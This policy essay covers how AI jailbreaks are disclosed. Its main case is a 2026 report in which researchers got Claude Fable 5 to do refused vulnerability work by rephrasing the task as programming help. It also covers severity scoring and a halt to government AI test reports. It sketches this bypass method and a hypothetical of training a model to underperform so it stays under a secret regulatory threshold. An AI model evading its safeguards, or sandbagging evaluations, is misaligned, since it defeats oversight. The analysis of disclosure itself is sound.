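| What a finder may publish | The flaw, after written confirmation | That the programme exists and that they take part | The flaw, after OpenAI authorises it | No prompts, answers, findings or communications |
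| Limit on the secrecy | None stated | None stated | OpenAI aims to authorise within 90 days | None stated |

Both companies are thus more open about ordinary security flaws than about bypasses. Security researchers identify software flaws by CVE numbers, which refer to entries in a shared public catalogue. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to important flaws in software that it distributes, and agrees a disclosure date with the finder once it has a fix. It excludes bypasses from this process. Customers can look up whether OpenAI has repaired a known flaw in one of its applications, but they have no comparable list of bypasses that OpenAI has confirmed or blocked.

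OpenAI keeps more freedom to publish when it finds the flaw itself. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it discovers in other people's software. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but reserves the right to publish without it if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't answer or hasn't acted diligently, or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. These exceptions are sensible and close to CERT/CC's, but OpenAI's public descriptions of its biology bounties don't offer participants any of them. OpenAI also says it will generally not take part in other companies' bug bounties, but gives no reason. The security firm VulnCheck does give reasons for avoiding some programmes. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out any that prohibit public disclosure or try to control the firm's work.

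The newest programme is for cyber bypasses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced it on HackerOne in the summer of 2026, when the model came back after a government order had taken it offline. The announcement invites researchers to submit bypasses for review but does not mention what they may publish afterwards. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), an account of the programme on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, does not mention this either. The blog's author, Chema Alonso, welcomes the programme as a sign that companies have begun to take bypasses as seriously as other flaws. If so, the terms for publication should be closer to the security bounty's than to the biology programme's, because many cyber bypasses expose abilities that defenders use every day.

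### How a bypass differs from a software flaw

In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic agrees with the security community that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Stricter terms for bypasses must therefore be justified by a difference between bypasses and software flaws. The two differ in several ways, not all of which favour secrecy.

A bypass may have no complete fix. Developers usually respond by training the model further or adjusting a classifier, a separate program that looks for dangerous requests and answers. Fable 5 has a new classifier that blocks the bypass that led to the model's withdrawal "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success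 in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic may notice and ban somebody who makes a hundred of them. Even so, the text of a bypass can stay useful to an attacker after the developer has declared it fixed.

This is a good reason to keep the technique secret for longer, perhaps permanently, but also a reason not to delay publishing everything else until there is a fix. If a fix is never complete, requiring one before publication means never publishing, and customers who rely on the safeguards will not learn how often they fail. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a bypass as more severe if no fix is likely soon, and less severe if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Both adjustments are reasonable for measuring danger, but together they give Anthropic the most reason to keep quiet about the bypasses customers most need to know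 about.

A bypass may also work on several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found bypasses using models that anyone could download, and many also worked on commercial models that the team could not inspect, though some resisted much better than others. The Megamos Crypto chip posed a similar problem because many manufacturers used it in their cars. Whoever finds such a bypass should warn every affected developer privately and quickly. Public release of the technique has to wait longer, because one company's fix leaves the others exposed. But it should not wait indefinitely for the slowest company, because that company's customers have the greatest need for a warning.

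Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can fix a bypass in those copies, although the developer can release a better version. This is a weaker argument for secrecy than it was for car keys, because someone who holds the weights can often train the safeguards away without needing a clever prompt. Hiding the prompt therefore protects little. Businesses that run such a model for their own customers can put a filter in front of it, but only if somebody tells them that it needs one. For released weights, it is therefore usually better to warn people widely than to keep the bypass secret for long, unless the same technique also works on a stronger model that the public can use only through its developer.

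Some differences between software flaws and safeguard bypasses favour shorter secrecy for bypasses. Project Zero withholds details for 30 days after a fix because millions of people have to install it. When Anthropic changes a classifier on its own servers, every user of that service gets the change at once. Attackers also learn less from such a change than from a software patch. VulnCheck treats any published patch as a public disclosure because experts can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. Outsiders cannot examine a classifier on a company's servers and can see only that some requests have stopped working.

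However, many bypasses are ordinary text that anyone can paste, while a software flaw often takes skill to exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of people who could use a discovery but not make it is therefore unusually large. Together with the incomplete fixes, this seems to me the best justification for treating the text of a bypass more strictly than the code for attacking a browser, but it does not justify hiding that the bypass existed.

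### Proposals for safe harbours and shared flaw reports

Researchers who stay outside the bounties avoid their non-disclosure agreements but can still lose their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and four co-authors, summarises the group's 2024 study of seven leading developers. The developers' terms of service often prohibited the kind of testing that finds bypasses, and some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. None of the seven offered researchers comprehensive protection. A suspended researcher can still publish what they have already found, but cannot check whether the fix works or test the next model. The risk of suspension may therefore deter researchers from publishing even if they have not signed a non-disclosure agreement.

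The group proposed a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith and follow reasonable rules on disclosure. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Companies already made such promises to people who looked for ordinary security flaws, and the US Department of Justice had also adopted safeguards for those people.

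Some developers offer researchers limited protection. OpenAI's security rules extend its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although they exclude bypasses from payment. The protection applies to research that follows the policy, which requires confidentiality until OpenAI authorises release, so a researcher who publishes a bypass without permission may lose the protection. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone judges what counts as good faith, and bypasses are out of scope. The 2024 study proposed taking some of these decisions away from the companies by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers and by giving suspended users a proper appeal.

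*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form that would record which system and version a flaw affects, how to reproduce it and whom it could harm. Developers would accept reports on a much wider range of flaws than their bounties now cover. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who needed to act on it, including other developers with the same weakness and businesses that had built products on the model. The public would be told about the flaw after these recipients had time to respond.

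Under such a scheme, someone who found a bypass in one company's model would no longer have to guess which other models it affected or negotiate with each developer. The centre could test the bypass on several models and alert their developers on the same day. If it also adopted Project Zero's practice, it would announce within a week that it had received a report about certain models, and publish the results on a fixed date. It could share the technique only with vetted readers, much as IBBIS does with the withheld protein data.

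The centre is the weak point. It would be an obvious target for thieves because it would hold working bypasses for the most capable models in the world, many of them only partly fixed. Somebody would also have to pay for it and take responsibility for its decisions, and a sensible plan for the bird flu papers failed because no agency wanted the job. CERT/CC already does this kind of coordination for software. Its rule of publishing after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix, would be reckless for the text of a biological bypass but workable for a notice that one exists.

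### The developers' objections

One reason OpenAI gives for excluding model safety problems from its security bounty is that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is largely accurate, and a 90-day deadline for a full fix would often be unrealistic as a result. It does not explain the secrecy in OpenAI's biology programme, which treats a universal bypass as discrete enough to test against five questions and pays $50,000 for one.

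The number of reports is a more practical concern. Anyone can produce a trivial bypass; OpenAI's example is getting a model to use rude language. Anthropic made its May 2025 programme invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. A shared centre would also receive many reports and need to reject most of them quickly. But a company can limit who takes part, or which bypasses it pays for, and still let participants discuss their results.

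Developers could also argue that even a bare notice is dangerous, because attackers would learn from it that searching for a bypass is worthwhile. This risk, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, is real but small here, because attackers already assume that every public model has bypasses, and companies advertise large rewards for finding them. A notice that named the harmful subject or hinted at the method would narrow the search and need more care. Attackers would learn very little from a notice that gave only the model, the date of the report and the date of the next announcement, and customers could use it to see when a developer had left a known bypass open for months.

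## The unpublished report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government acted on a report in which Amazon researchers described a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The government's response kept the model offline for nearly three weeks. Almost nobody has read the report, so customers, rival developers and most security experts had to judge that decision from other people's descriptions of the report.

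### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. Amazon was one of the first Glasswing partners and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

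Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models, not just Anthropic's.

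There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department export-control directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without the government's approval.

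The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington for talks by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

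### Who held the report

Amazon wrote the report and, according to Axios, shared it with administration officials on the Thursday night. Anthropic also had a copy by Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes reviewing a report that the company believed to be the basis of the order, and complains that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic was therefore not certain, on the day it withdrew the model, that it had the right report. By 30 June it identified the Amazon report as the basis of the order without qualification.

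Katie Moussouris is the only person outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government known to have read the report. She is the chief executive of Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

Amazon's reasons for running the tests are less clear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan could not establish whether the tests were Amazon's own idea. The answer affects who could reasonably decide whether to publish the findings. A company that tests a partner's product on its own initiative can normally publish what its contract allows, while one advising a government may feel bound to leave the decision to officials.

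The report still appears to be unpublished. Amazon told reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details of those discussions. This is a better explanation for not discussing the phone calls than for not discussing the research. Anthropic summarised the findings in its 30 June post but did not publish them in full.

### The government's stated concern

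The government has explained itself mainly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the threshold Mythos had set. Officials seem to have feared that a bypass would turn Fable, which anyone could use, into something close to Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

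Officials may have had other evidence. Axios reports that at least five more companies called the administration on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed to have bypassed Fable. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official later said the government had also run its own tests. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method. Semafor could not say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

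If officials relied on more than the Amazon report, proving the report trivial would not fully answer their concerns. They have published neither their test results nor the other companies' complaints, so outsiders can't tell how much weight either deserved.

### Anthropic's claim about weaker models

Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked, but argued that it had unlocked nothing dangerous. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. A technique that gets into this margin technically bypasses the safeguards, but it unlocks only requests that Anthropic would be willing to allow if it could reliably tell them from dangerous ones.

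Anthropic classes finding software flaws as low-risk if other widely available models can find the same flaws, and as high-risk if they can't. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

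This is good evidence that the results in the report were no great help to attackers, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the researchers tested, say, ten flawed files and every model found all ten flaws, the test was too easy to show whether a bypassed Fable could find flaws that no other model could. Testing that would require trying the same technique on much harder code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results from harder tests.

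Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable to block, yet it describes what the bypass got Fable to do, including the exploit demonstration, as routine defensive work. The demonstration is presumably harmless, since Haiku 4.5 can write it too. But an official who read the list and then the report could reasonably have thought that Fable had done something it was supposed to refuse.

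### Katie Moussouris's reading

Moussouris published her judgement on 15 June in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. The researchers had taken open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable and two other Claude models to check it for security problems. Fable refused. The researchers then rephrased the task as ordinary programming help and, through several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts for testing fixes. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

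Her account adds that some of the vulnerabilities were in code written for the study. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, left this out and described the vulnerabilities as minor and "previously known". The new code makes the study slightly more informative, because its flaws could not have been in the model's training data, as published ones may have been.

The descriptions also differ on how close the output came to attack code. Moussouris wrote of scripts that test patches. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that somebody could turn the scripts into "proof of concept" code, which exploits a flaw to show that it is real. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the bypass let Fable write such code. Anthropic later agreed that this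 had happened once. These accounts could all describe the same few pages, but each gives a different idea of how serious the finding was.

Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she had some reason to soften her criticism but did not. However, Anthropic chose her, and her public views gave it reason to expect that she would be sceptical of export controls on a security tool. She had spent years renegotiating an international agreement on exports of hacking tools because its first wording had threatened ordinary defensive work. She is well qualified to judge whether a script is dangerous, and Anthropic's choice of her doesn't make her wrong, but the public has only one expert reading of the report, from someone an interested party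 selected. If Amazon and the government had each sent the report to an expert of their own choosing, readers could have compared the verdicts.

Dozens of security experts supported her conclusion in an open letter the same day. They named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi among the models that could do what the bypass reports described. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. They use these other models in their work, so their letter is good evidence of what those models can do, but it adds little about what the Amazon researchers had found.

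### What outsiders could check

| Claim | Who made it | Could an outsider test it in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable refused a lot of harmless security work | Users and the open letter | Yes, with an ordinary account, until the evening of 12 June |
| Weaker models can find flaws in open-source code | Anthropic and the open letter | Yes, on code of the outsider's own choosing |
| Weaker models find the same flaws that Fable found | Anthropic | No, because nobody had published the samples written for the study or said which open-source code the researchers used |
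| The bypass reached no abilities unique to Mythos | Anthropic | No, because this needs the full technique and a working copy of Fable |
| Fable was a threat of a kind that other models were not | US officials | No, because the government did not publish its tests |
| A Chinese-linked group had used the bypass | Unnamed sources | No |

The third claim could have been made testable. Anthropic said on 12 June that other models could find the flaws without any bypass. Amazon, or Anthropic with Amazon's consent, could therefore have published the code samples and a list of the flaws without any of the prompts. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could then have checked within an afternoon whether it found them. Much of the code was already public, and so were the flaws in it. This would have released the test design but withheld the elicitation method, and it would have settled the most useful factual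 question in the dispute.

The case for hiding the method itself was not strong either. Fable was offline between 12 June and 1 July, so nobody could use the method on it then, and Moussouris had described it publicly by the third day. If Anthropic was right, an attacker could get the same help just by asking a cheaper model. Secrecy made sense if the government was right that the technique worked well beyond the report's examples. But then the government had even more reason to publish at least its conclusion, because the companies relying on Fable's safeguards needed to know that those safeguards had failed badly.

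Outsiders also could not verify the fix. Anthropic said its new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. The first figure could mean as many as ten successes per thousand attempts and the second means one, but neither can be checked without the prompts Anthropic used in its test. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Defenders can measure how often this happens but not how much protection the classifier provides. In July, Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this disruption was exactly the harm she had predicted.

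The most reassuring statement about the safeguards came from CAISI, the government's testing body, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic's post of 30 June says that CAISI's researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and told the company to do more.

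Both accounts could be true, since CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but one repair was inadequate. But Anthropic's sentence also covers the earlier safeguards, which the government had just considered weak enough to justify a recall. A short report from CAISI would resolve this, but one is unlikely because CAISI has been ordered to stop publishing. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the outcome. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, and mentioned no test result.

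### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. Anthropic called this one narrow and officials called it a threat to national security, and the word "jailbreak" covered both descriptions. Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were discussing a joint framework for judging such cases. On 30 June Anthropic outlined one that it was drafting with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Within days it published a fuller version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

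An assessor scores the bypass on four axes:

- capability gain, meaning how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

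The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the bypass CJS-0.

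Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic described it, would probably also rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. On that view, the discoverability score would not matter, and publishing the method would not make it more serious. Officials who thought Fable had provided capabilities close to those of Mythos would have started with a high capability gain and might have arrived at CJS-3 or CJS-4. The scale would have helped both sides see in June that they disagreed about capability gain, though it would not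 have settled the argument. Capability gain is also the axis that outsiders could best have checked with the report's test design.

### What the scale rewards

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's example of a critical bypass, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Suppose that a researcher discovers this prompt first, sends it to Anthropic and tells nobody else. Call the scores for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation *g*, *b* and *e*, and the full score for discoverability *d*:

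confidential: *g* + *b* + *e* + 0

public: *g* + *b* + *e* + *d*

The prompt does the same things to the model whether it is confidential or public. In an example with invented numbers, the first three scores add up to 9, *d* is 2 and the critical level starts at 10. The confidential prompt then scores 9, which is high, and the public one scores 11, which is critical. Publication alone would have made the bypass several times more serious on Anthropic's scale.

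Considering whether a bypass is public makes sense when measuring immediate danger, and Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. Criminals can't use a prompt they don't have, and a company with two equally powerful bypasses should first fix the one circulating on the internet.

The same number is misleading when people use it to judge how good the safeguards are. Anthropic also wants developers to use the scale when they tell governments and industry partners about risk. A developer with five confidential bypasses could then truthfully report lower levels than a rival whose same five bypasses were public, although their safeguards would be equally weak. After what happened in June, developers have good reason to want the lower number. The scale therefore adds to their motives for keeping researchers under non-disclosure agreements, without offering researchers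 anything in exchange, such as a date after which they may publish.

The scale may reward researchers for impatience, because someone whose confidential report has waited months for a fix can move it up the queue by publishing the technique. Everyone else should want to prevent that. Software researchers avoid this choice with a deadline that both sides know from the start. Anthropic could do something similar within its scale by letting the zero for confidentiality expire, say after 90 days without a fix, so that an old bypass gradually became more urgent even if nobody had leaked it.

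The draft also has two scoring rules that conflict in cases like Amazon's. A technique so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the full score, while a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Both rules apply to a simple rewording that many users would find by accident and that a reputable company reports privately. The first rule should take precedence, because a reporter's discretion does not stop other people from having the same idea. The draft does not explain who counts as a trusted reporter, either. Amazon kept its report from the public but gave it to the government, and Anthropic might be tempted to trust the next company less for doing the same.

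Other scoring systems handle publicity differently. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents an earlier score for bypasses that uses three factors, none of which is whether the technique is public. CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, gives each flaw a base score and then adjusts it separately for whether attack code is circulating. That seems the better model here. Anthropic could report the first three axes as one number describing the weakness, and discoverability as another describing how urgent the threat is now. A company could then lower its discoverability score by keeping a technique secret, but it would have to improve its safeguards to lower the weakness score.

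Among security practitioners, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed the idea of a common scale, arguing that jailbreaks will never be fully solved and so need a standard ranking. Moussouris has a more basic objection. She thinks much of what companies now call a bypass is ordinary defensive work that they should not be blocking. A scale that scores such cases zero partly answers her objection, but the new classifier still blocks them. In November 2026 Anthropic's post still described the scale as an early draft.

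Anthropic made firmer promises to the government. It promised to notify officials quickly of significant bypasses, share its new safeguards with them for testing, and show them its reports on malicious use before publication. It did not promise to tell the public when it confirms a serious bypass, or to publish what the government's testers find.

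## The halt to public reports by the US testing centre

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. A government order three days later took Fable 5 offline. When Fable 5 came back in July, the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI's testers thought of the model's safeguards.

### What CAISI published before June

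CAISI had always tested more models than it reported on. According to press accounts, it has carried out more than 40 evaluations. However, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists only four reports on particular models among the centre's public output up to June 2026. Two are on joint tests of American models with UK AISI, from late 2024, when the centre was still US AISI. The other two are on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list may be incomplete, and one report can cover several models, but CAISI evidently never published most of its evaluations.

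The testing agreements help to explain why CAISI had published so little about American models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about newer testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The halt in June therefore deprived the public of less information about American models than it might seem, since so little had been published before it.

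CAISI's first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The second, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, came out on 1 May 2026. It describes nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were "held out", meaning that the tasks were not public and developers could not easily have trained their models on them. The table gives some of the results.

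| Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
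| Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

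DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance to avoid picking tests that suited its conclusion. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking figure, which matters most for judging danger, is the least reliable because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the tasks.

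An outsider could check much of this because the model and seven of the nine benchmarks were available to anyone, and CAISI published the settings, agent type and computing budgets it had used. Of the layers of a finding, it released the conclusion, the scores, most of the test design and much of the elicitation method.

### The executive order and the reported halt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber abilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies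 are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

Section 3(b) adds a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In return, the government offers protections including confidentiality and nondisclosure. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as a licensing requirement.

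The order does not mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. It does not require anyone to stop publishing or forbid the agencies from publishing an unclassified summary. It covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no grounds for withholding a report on biological or chemical risks. It does not define "researcher", specify who decides what is "appropriate", or set a date for declassifying anything.

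The halt is known only from press reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s story, which relied on unnamed sources. According to that story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman replied that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she did not confirm or explain the halt.

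Rivalry between agencies, as well as security, may have motivated the halt. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and an agency that wins control of disputed work has reason to want its rival not to publish. There is no direct evidence that rivalry drove the decision, but the published facts fit either explanation.

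Nobody has reported that the government classified CAISI's evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, describes the centre's remit as leading "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. Classification is a formal decision with rules about who may take it, whereas an instruction not to publish can be given in a phone call. Officials gave the public no text, reasons or end date for this instruction. If the pause was to last only while agencies carried out the order, it should have ended around 1 August, when the 60 days ran out.

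### The report that appeared anyway

On 17 July, more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s story, NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable model of that kind at its release, and that its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from five months before. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attack code. The halt was therefore either narrower than the first reports suggested or open to exceptions, and officials have not explained which.

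The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also contains scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had worried officials in June. ExploitBench, one of its two main cyber tests, gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's browser engine and measures how powerful an attack the model can build. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. Under OpenAI's 2025 publication clause, a private tester would have needed permission to publish such a result.

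During the halt, which concern about Mythos had helped to cause, a report on another developer's model included an official measurement of Mythos's hacking ability as a comparison. Officials had probably never objected to publishing scores as such. The less likely explanation is that they considered a bare score for Mythos too dangerous to publish in June and had changed their minds by July.

The choice of which reports to publish also creates a bias. Although CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, the government had made no commitment to publish the results whatever they showed. Since the centre became CAISI in June 2025, the model reports on NIST's pages have all been about Chinese models, and they mostly show American models in the lead. The reports may well be accurate, but readers have no comparable series on what worried CAISI's testers about the American models. Companies' own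 documents do not provide this information either, since Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI.

### Reasons to classify the tests

A good test of hacking ability is itself dangerous. ExploitBench uses flaws that the vendor has already patched and tells the model where each one is, so it measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos frightens defenders because it finds unknown ones. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes models that can discover thousands of them in widely used software, faster than anyone can fix them. To measure that ability, testers want flaws that the model can't have read about. A set of real, unpatched flaws would work very well, but if it leaked, attackers could use it immediately. The NSA could also build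 tasks from its knowledge of how foreign states attack American networks, but only if the tasks stay secret.

Publishing a test also makes it less reliable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds AI tests and has worked with CAISI, told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need tests of their own. Scale sells such tests, but the worry is also common among people who don't. The DeepSeek evaluation, often cited as an example, is weaker evidence of training for the test than it seems. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the hidden PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini's score fell as far as V4 Pro's between the two, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder. Even so, the hidden test revealed a large gap between models that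 looked nearly equal on the public one, and a government needs to see such gaps when deciding which models are dangerous.

A published threshold would be easy to avoid. Suppose a model was covered if it solved at least 60% of 200 secret tasks, and a new model solved 126 (63%). A developer that knew the rule and roughly what the tasks involved could train the model to fail seven more, lowering its score to 59.5% and leaving it almost as dangerous. Secrecy does not remove this risk completely, since a developer could submit several versions and infer the threshold from the answers, but the NSA would at least see it doing so.

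Foreign governments also read these reports. They can learn from the scores which American model is most worth stealing, and from the list of tests what American testers do not look for. Each figure may be harmless alone, but a rival intelligence service that collects a year's worth could work out how well the United States understands its own models and foreign ones.

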